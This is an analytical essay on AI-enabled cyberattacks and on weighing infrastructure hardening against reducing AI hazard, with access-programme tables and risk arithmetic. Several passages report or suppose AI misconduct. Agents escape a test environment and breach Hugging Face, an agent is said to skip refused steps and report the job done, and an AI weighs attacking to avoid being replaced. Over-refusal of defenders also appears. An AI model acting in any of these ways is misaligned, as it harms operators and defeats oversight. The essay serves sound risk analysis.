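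A February 2026 paper described training agents to discover zero-days as largely unexplored. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months later, so such agents now exist and developers have to decide how to contain them. The record on containment is poor. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped from a test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A cyber range would need much better isolation than that test environment had.

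It is also unclear whether an agent can be good at defence without also being good at attack. To confirm that a repair works, an agent usually has to try an attack on both the old and new versions of the software. Repairs also reveal information that attackers can use. Ament and colleagues showed that GLM-5.3 could build working Firefox exploits from published fixes.

The International AI Safety Report is more cautious, leaving open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. It recommends safeguards against the uncontrolled spread of offensive abilities, but warns that broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive tools, because automated flaw-finding is useful to both sides. Defenders are already slower to adopt AI in critical sectors, partly because there is no standard way to check the quality of these tools. Quality matters less to a ransomware gang, which can use a tool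 that fails nine times out of ten, than to a water utility, which can't use one that occasionally stops the pumps.

### Stronger tools for defenders first

In a 2025 report, Ee and Kraprayoon coined the term "differential access" for shaping who gets advanced hacking abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. This includes keeping the abilities from attackers and actively getting them to defenders. Developers could, for example, train models for the tasks that help defenders most, such as listing an organisation's machines or connecting related alerts. Such models could still help attackers, since an intruder could also use a list of the organisation's machines.

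In April 2026 the two leading companies controlled access differently. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to a little over 40 other organisations. OpenAI added new tiers to a broader programme that gave people stronger capabilities if they proved more about their identity (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). Users in the top tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had fewer restrictions on sensitive security work.

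Releasing a model to only a few organisations leaves most defenders without it. A broader release reaches more small organisations, but each additional user might misuse the model or lose a password that gives an attacker access to it.

The programmes have changed a lot since then, and the table shows their current terms. These come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company expanded in October 2026, and from OpenAI's help page for its programme, Daybreak. The last column covers Mythos 5.2 and the GPT-6.2 models.

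| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Fewer refusals on the newest models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Yes |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Yes |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Yes |
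| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking patches | No |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests, controlled research on flaws | Yes |

Anthropic and OpenAI have partly switched access policies. An independent researcher can now apply to use Anthropic's strongest model for defensive work with fewer refusals, but can't get the same access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, because OpenAI requires Daybreak Red for it. OpenAI still lets everyone use its models for ordinary code review and patching, but requires a further approval for its specialised GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Anthropic's top tier.

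Identity checks make misuse riskier for users, but they can't predict what an approved user will do later or prevent the theft of their login. Anthropic therefore requires organisations in the Defense Access tier to use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. Many organisations would have to improve their security before they could get AI help with defence.

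A small utility is more likely to get a strong model through a supplier. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it would build the model into existing defensive tools to help hospitals and utilities, among others. This is probably the quickest way to reach organisations without a security team, but many utilities could end up depending on one model they didn't choose.

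Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. This differential access could backfire if the newest model is misaligned, because defenders would use it on the most important software first.

### Defenders who get locked out

Refusals can also hinder defenders in the middle of an attack. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, it first sent the attack logs to commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

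*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse to help defenders, using 2,390 requests that students made while defending computers against professional attackers in a competition. The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests, counting answers too vague to be useful as refusals. They refused 43.8 percent of requests to harden a system and 34.3 percent of requests to analyse malware. They refused none of the requests to analyse logs, so these results would not have led anyone to expect Hugging Face's problem.

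Explaining that the work was authorised seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8 percent of requests that included an explanation such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6 percent of the others. Attackers often lie about being authorised, so the models may have learned to distrust such claims. When the researchers removed the explanations from the refused requests and tried again, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7 percent. Some of that fall may be due to chance, since a model that refuses a request once might accept it the next time.

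The three models in the study date from 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. But even a modest refusal rate could be a serious problem for an AI agent working alone. If an agent needs help with ten steps to secure the utility's network, and a model independently refuses each with a probability of 12.2 percent, the agent has only about a 27 percent chance of getting help with all ten. A person who is refused can rephrase the request or do the step by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might skip the step and report that the job is finished.

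In an opinion piece for CEPA, a policy institute, the consultant Brian Williamson argues that the Hugging Face case shows restrictions at best delay attackers and at worst put defenders at a disadvantage. He wants governments to embrace open models, including Chinese ones. Hugging Face was more careful and said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Its investigators needed a model that would read attack code, and meeting that need doesn't require giving everyone a model that will write such code.

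The verification programmes are meant to allow this sort of work, but defenders have to join before they need them. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were active for only about five days. Approved users may still run into refusals. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own computers before an incident. A utility with one overworked technician is unlikely to manage that alone, so it would need a supplier that has already done it.

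## How much hardening lowers the probability of catastrophe

Giving every small utility a well-prepared supplier would cost money that governments could instead spend on preventing dangerous AI. A simple model helps compare these uses of money, although nobody knows the right inputs. The inputs here are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

Let A be the probability that a dangerous AI, or a person using one, makes a serious attempt to cause a catastrophe over some period. Let S be the probability that the attempt succeeds. The probability of catastrophe is then P = A × S. If A is 20 percent and S is 50 percent, P is 10 percent.

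Better alignment and tighter control of models mainly lower A. If they halve it, P falls to 5 percent, whether the attacker would have used hacking, a pathogen or persuasion. Hardening mainly lowers S, and only for plans that involve the hardened systems. If better software, patching and monitoring halve the chance that a break-in succeeds, how far P falls depends on what else the attackers could do.

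### One plan, several plans, or no plan without a break-in

Some attackers have only one plan. Suppose 40 percent of attempts rely on a break-in, 60 percent rely on something else, and both kinds succeed half the time. Halving the success rate of break-ins lowers S to 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 50% = 40%, so P falls from 10 percent to 8 percent. Criminals and terrorists often have only one plan because hackers can't easily become virologists, though AI may make that switch easier.

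An attacker with several plans will choose the one most likely to work. Suppose a break-in would work 50 percent of the time and the next-best plan 45 percent. If hardening cuts the break-in's chances to 25 percent, the attacker switches to the other plan, and P falls only to 9 percent. Demski expects a misaligned superintelligence to behave roughly this way.

Hardening helps most if every plan has to start with a break-in. For example, an AI might have to break out of its developer's servers before it could do anything else. Halving the chance that a break-in succeeds then halves S, and P falls to 5 percent.

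| What attackers can do | P at the start | A halved | Break-in success halved | Break-ins impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each has one plan, and 40% plan a break-in | 10% | 5% | 8% | 6% |
| They switch to a plan that works 45% of the time | 10% | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| Every plan needs a break-in | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0% |

In every row, halving A lowers P at least as much as halving the success of break-ins, but it may also cost much more. If attackers each have one plan, hardening lowers P by two percentage points and halving A lowers it by five, so hardening is better value only if it costs less than 40 percent as much. If attackers switch plans, hardening has to cost less than a fifth as much. If every plan needs a break-in, hardening only has to cost less than halving A. Two people who agree on the costs could therefore still disagree about which strategy to fund, because they make different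 assumptions about attackers' plans.

If the three rows are equally likely, hardening would lower P to about 7.3 percent on average, a little over half the benefit of halving A. This probably overstates the benefit of hardening against a very capable attacker, who has several routes that don't require a break-in.

Against an attacker who switches plans, defenders gain most of the benefit when they block the last good plan. If they also halve the success rate of the next-best plan, to 22.5 percent, the attacker goes back to breaking in, which works 25 percent of the time, and P falls to 5 percent. The first defence lowered P by one percentage point and the second by four. The second would not have lowered P on its own, because the break-in would still have worked half the time.

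This favours defences that interfere with many plans at once, such as air filters, over those that block only one, such as a vaccine against a single pathogen. Moulange notes in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that an attacker can choose among more than 1,500 pathogens known to infect people.

### Discouraging the attempt

In these examples, A stayed the same while S fell. But Buterin expects an AI with a lot to lose to hold back if it might fail. If he's right, lowering S would also lower A.

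Suppose an AI would gain G if its attack succeeded and lose L if it failed, compared with carrying on as before. If S is the probability of success, the attack is worthwhile on average only if S × G is greater than (1 − S) × L, which means S must be greater than L / (G + L). For an AI that already runs much of the world, G might be 10 and L might be 9. It would attack only if S were above about 47 percent, so lowering S from 50 percent to 45 percent would deter it. For an AI that expects its developers to replace it next month, G might also be 10 but L only 1. It would attack if S were above about 9 percent, so even halving S from 50 percent to 25 percent wouldn't deter it.

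Nobody can know these values in advance. If many are possible, A would probably fall gradually as S fell. Suppose A falls in proportion to S. If attackers switch plans, S falls to 45 percent and A to 18 percent, so P is 8.1 percent instead of the 9 percent it would be with A unchanged. If every plan needs a break-in, S and A both halve and P falls to 2.5 percent, compared with 5 percent from halving A alone.

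Discouraging attackers can also backfire. When each attacker has one plan, break-ins account for 8 of the 20 percentage points in A. If hardening halves both the number of break-in attempts and their success rate, and the discouraged attackers give up, P falls to 7 percent. If they instead switch to plans that work half the time, P is 9 percent, compared with 8 percent if they had kept trying to break in.

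Some historical evidence suggests that hardening reduces the number of attackers. According to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the research organisation GovAI, better cybersecurity has made major computer worms much harder to launch, and the recent ones have come from states. GovAI thinks many others would launch worms if AI made it easier again. The OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems are a less encouraging example, since they kept trying after repeated failures, presumably because failing had no consequences for them.

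Deterrence also depends on what the attacker believes about S. An AI that overrates its own abilities might attack anyway, and defences can't deter an attacker that doesn't know about them.

### Attackers who try again

A misaligned AI might get only one chance to take over, but thousands of people could try to misuse the same model. If each of N attempts independently succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

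| Chance of success per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 39% |

Halving p from 1 percent to 0.5 percent lowers the risk from 100 attempts from 63 percent to 39 percent, but it barely lowers the risk from 1,000 attempts. To bring that risk down to 39 percent as well, defenders would have to cut p to a twentieth of its original value.

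Restricting models has the same difficulty. Preventing half of 100 attempts lowers the risk to about 39 percent, just as halving p does. But preventing half of 1,000 attempts still leaves 500, and at least one of those would almost certainly succeed.

Moulange makes a similar point about biology, where attackers can keep attacking until someone catches or deters them, but defenders can't let even one pandemic start. Catching attackers makes a big difference. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt and never gives up, but each failure carries a 10 percent chance of arrest. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then only about 9 percent. Halving the chance of success per attempt lowers that to about 5 percent. With no chance of arrest, the attacker would be certain to succeed eventually in either case. Monitoring and tracing therefore make other kinds of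 hardening more valuable, at least against people. An AI with copies in several countries would be harder to stop.

The attempts may not be independent, either. If 1,000 attackers all use the same model against the same program, they tend to find the same flaws, and so to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, either all of them can get in or none can. If the chance that they all can is 1 percent, halving it halves the risk, however many attackers there are.

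### Surviving an attack that works

Multiplying A by S gives the chance of a catastrophe but leaves out whether people could recover from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accounts for recovery with a formula that, in simpler symbols, is P(E) = C × (1 − Q) + R. Here E is an existential outcome, such as permanent human disempowerment, C is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and Q is the probability that such a catastrophe doesn't lead to E. R is the probability of reaching E without such a catastrophe, for instance because people gradually hand over control.

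If C is 10 percent, Q is 80 percent and R is 1 percent, P(E) is 3 percent. Halving C or raising Q to 90 percent lowers P(E) to 2 percent, and doing both lowers it to 1.5 percent. R stays at 1 percent in each case.

Hardening can act on both C and Q. Fixing a flaw in a login page helps prevent a catastrophe, while pumps that people can work by hand help a town survive one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly separates "resistance" measures, which act before a shock to make it less likely or less severe, from "absorption" measures, which keep critical functions going during it.

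Manual operation could also help people stop an AI that had escaped. To stop it, a government might have to restrict or shut down critical infrastructure such as communications networks. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends preparing society for the harm that such a shutdown would cause. If shutting down a network also cut off the water supply, officials might hesitate until it was too late. They could act sooner if utilities had practised working without the network.

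The same paper calls resilience "highly tractable", in contrast to slowing AI down, which is politically contentious, and solving alignment, which may not be technically possible in time. This is believable for hand-operated pumps and stored water but too optimistic for software, because organisations install patches slowly.

### What researchers have estimated

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much hardening infrastructure would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calls attempts to quantify AI risk "nascent". It describes a study that used more than 12,000 real incidents in which attackers used AI to identify which difficult steps of an attack become easier with AI. Results like these can help defenders decide which step to make harder, but they don't measure the effect of hardening on A or S.

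The closest estimate comes from biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The estimate fell back to 0.4 percent if AI models also had safeguards and the law required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and similar material.

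A constant yearly risk of 1.5 percent comes to about 14 percent over ten years, and one of 0.4 percent comes to about 4 percent. The experts thought the two measures together would remove nearly all the risk that AI added. But the combined figure doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from screening, which is closer to hardening, and how much comes from safeguards on models, which reduce the hazard.

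The respondents also underestimated AI progress. The median respondent didn't expect models to match the virologists until after 2030, but when the researchers then tested this, they found that models already did. The respondents' confidence in safeguards may be equally mistaken, especially for open-weight models.

GovAI ran a small pilot survey on cyberattacks in 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, asking security experts and successful forecasters. Their median estimate was that yearly damage from worms would rise two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, if AI became able to help people make them. But the experts disagreed about which rules on releasing and safeguarding models would reduce the risk most. Because the survey had so few respondents, it is better evidence of that disagreement than of the size of the damage.

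*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts on 24 kinds of risk. The experts thought "pragmatic mitigations" would make the harm less severe, but even with these they put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 10 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and above 5 percent for each of the 24 risks. This suggests they didn't expect any realistic mix of hardening and hazard reduction to be enough, but it doesn't show which of the two they would expand.

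People disagree much more about the overall danger than about any one defence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports forecasts from 22 people with opposing views. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent. Cutting the risk by a fifth would lower the probability by 4 percentage points on the first estimate and by about 0.02 points on the second. The two groups could therefore agree about how hardening compares with hazard reduction and still disagree about whether either is worth a billion dollars.

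Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Moulange notes that researchers often run randomised trials of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, and he wants similar trials of whether it helps expert biological defenders. Researchers could also run a trial with water utilities, giving a random half of them a new security tool and hiring testers to try to break into all of them. This would measure how much the tool lowers human attackers' success rate, but it wouldn't show what a misaligned AI would do next.

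### The hazard is hard to measure too

Nobody could be sure of having halved A. The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) resembles A × S. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. If they did, it thinks its precautions would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose "very unlikely" means 5 percent and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent. The chance that such misalignment exists and gets past the precautions is then 2 percent. The same words could also mean 1 percent and 80 percent, which would make the chance 0.2 percent, a tenth as large.

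Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument in an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. But they thought it was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, based on some examples Anthropic had left out of the public version.

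Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing the review, but removed nothing from it.

If the risk is low because models have limited ability, it will rise as they improve, unless alignment and safeguards improve too. Both factors could rise together, because an AI that is better at hiding its aims from its developers will probably also be better at breaking into utilities. If A and S both double, P quadruples. This makes hardening a weaker hedge, because prevention is most likely to fail when AI is advancing quickly, and defences are most likely to be out of date then too.

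A second review suggests how quickly this could happen. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger from AI that speeds up AI research, with much more access to Anthropic's private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

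Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report how their models do on alignment tests, but training may just have taught the models to pass them. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. A water utility can test its defenses more directly, by hiring someone to attack its login page.

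Measures against the hazard can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary, points out that Anthropic had an eleven-month gap in one of the automated filters meant to stop people from using its models to make known chemical and biological weapons. In the risk report itself, Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

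### Developers outside the rules

Halving A assumes that the measures reach every dangerous AI. Suppose 12 of the 20 percentage points in A come from developers who follow the rules, and 8 come from careless developers and people who have modified open-weight models. Halving only the first group's share leaves A at 14 percent and P at 7 percent. Hardening protects against AI from both groups. If each attacker has one plan, hardening lowers P to 8 percent, so the two strategies are much closer in effect than they first appeared.

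The second group may grow. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than OpenAI's GPT-3, according to figures that Bernardi and colleagues cite. They also mention Mistral, a French company that released some models without safeguards so that users could test and refine their own. Each additional developer makes a decision about safeguards that the others can't control, although most of those 56 models were surely harmless.

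Even careful developers can drop their safety commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the complaint that Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A gearbox that limits the chlorine dose doesn't depend on such a commitment, although a utility could still remove the gearbox.

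### Complacency

Hardening could raise A by making people less careful. If governments thought the water supply was safe, for example, they might let companies take more risks with AI. Against an attacker who switches plans, hardening lowers S from 50 percent to 45, so a rise in A from 20 percent to just over 22 would cancel the benefit. A would have to rise to 25 percent if attackers each have one plan, and to 40 percent if every plan needs a break-in.

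Complacency caused by hardening is most dangerous where hardening protects least. Officials could reduce it by describing defences as protection against particular attacks. Assurances about AI safety can also make operators complacent about hardening. For example, a utility that hears that AI companies have made their models safe may put off fixing its login page.

### Cost and speed

In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues thought that work on the risks from more advanced AI focused mainly on changing what the AI could do and who could get it. For comparison, they cited an OECD estimate that 27 percent of climate finance goes to adaptation. The right share for hardening could differ, because it depends on how much the next dollar would achieve in hardening compared with changing the AI or access to it.

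Hardening pays back some of its cost even if no AI ever attempts a catastrophe. If a utility spends $100,000 on better defences and they prevent $60,000 of ordinary ransomware damage, protection against dangerous AI has cost it $40,000. Alignment research can also partly pay for itself, because customers want AI that does what they ask, but slowing AI down by treaty means giving up some of AI's benefits.

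But a tool lowers S only if somebody uses it. Moulange complains that researchers announce AI tools to speed up vaccine development without checking whether vaccine developers need them, know about them or can get them to work. Utilities without technicians would also have trouble getting the tools they buy to work.

Rules on AI can sometimes take effect faster than hardening, and sooner than forecasters expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The survey question didn't quite cover this order, because the models were already available, but the order took effect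 far sooner than a utility could redesign its pumps.

Slowing down every leading developer for years is much harder. Suppose a plan like the AI Futures Project's would cut A from 20 percent to 5 percent but had a 10 percent chance of adoption, within the group's own range. On average, it would lower A to 18.5 percent and P to 9.25 percent, a slightly smaller improvement than hardening achieves against an attacker who switches plans. If governments did adopt it, P would be 2.5 percent. Hardening that halved the success rate of break-ins would match that only if every plan needed a break-in and the lower odds of success also deterred half the attempts.
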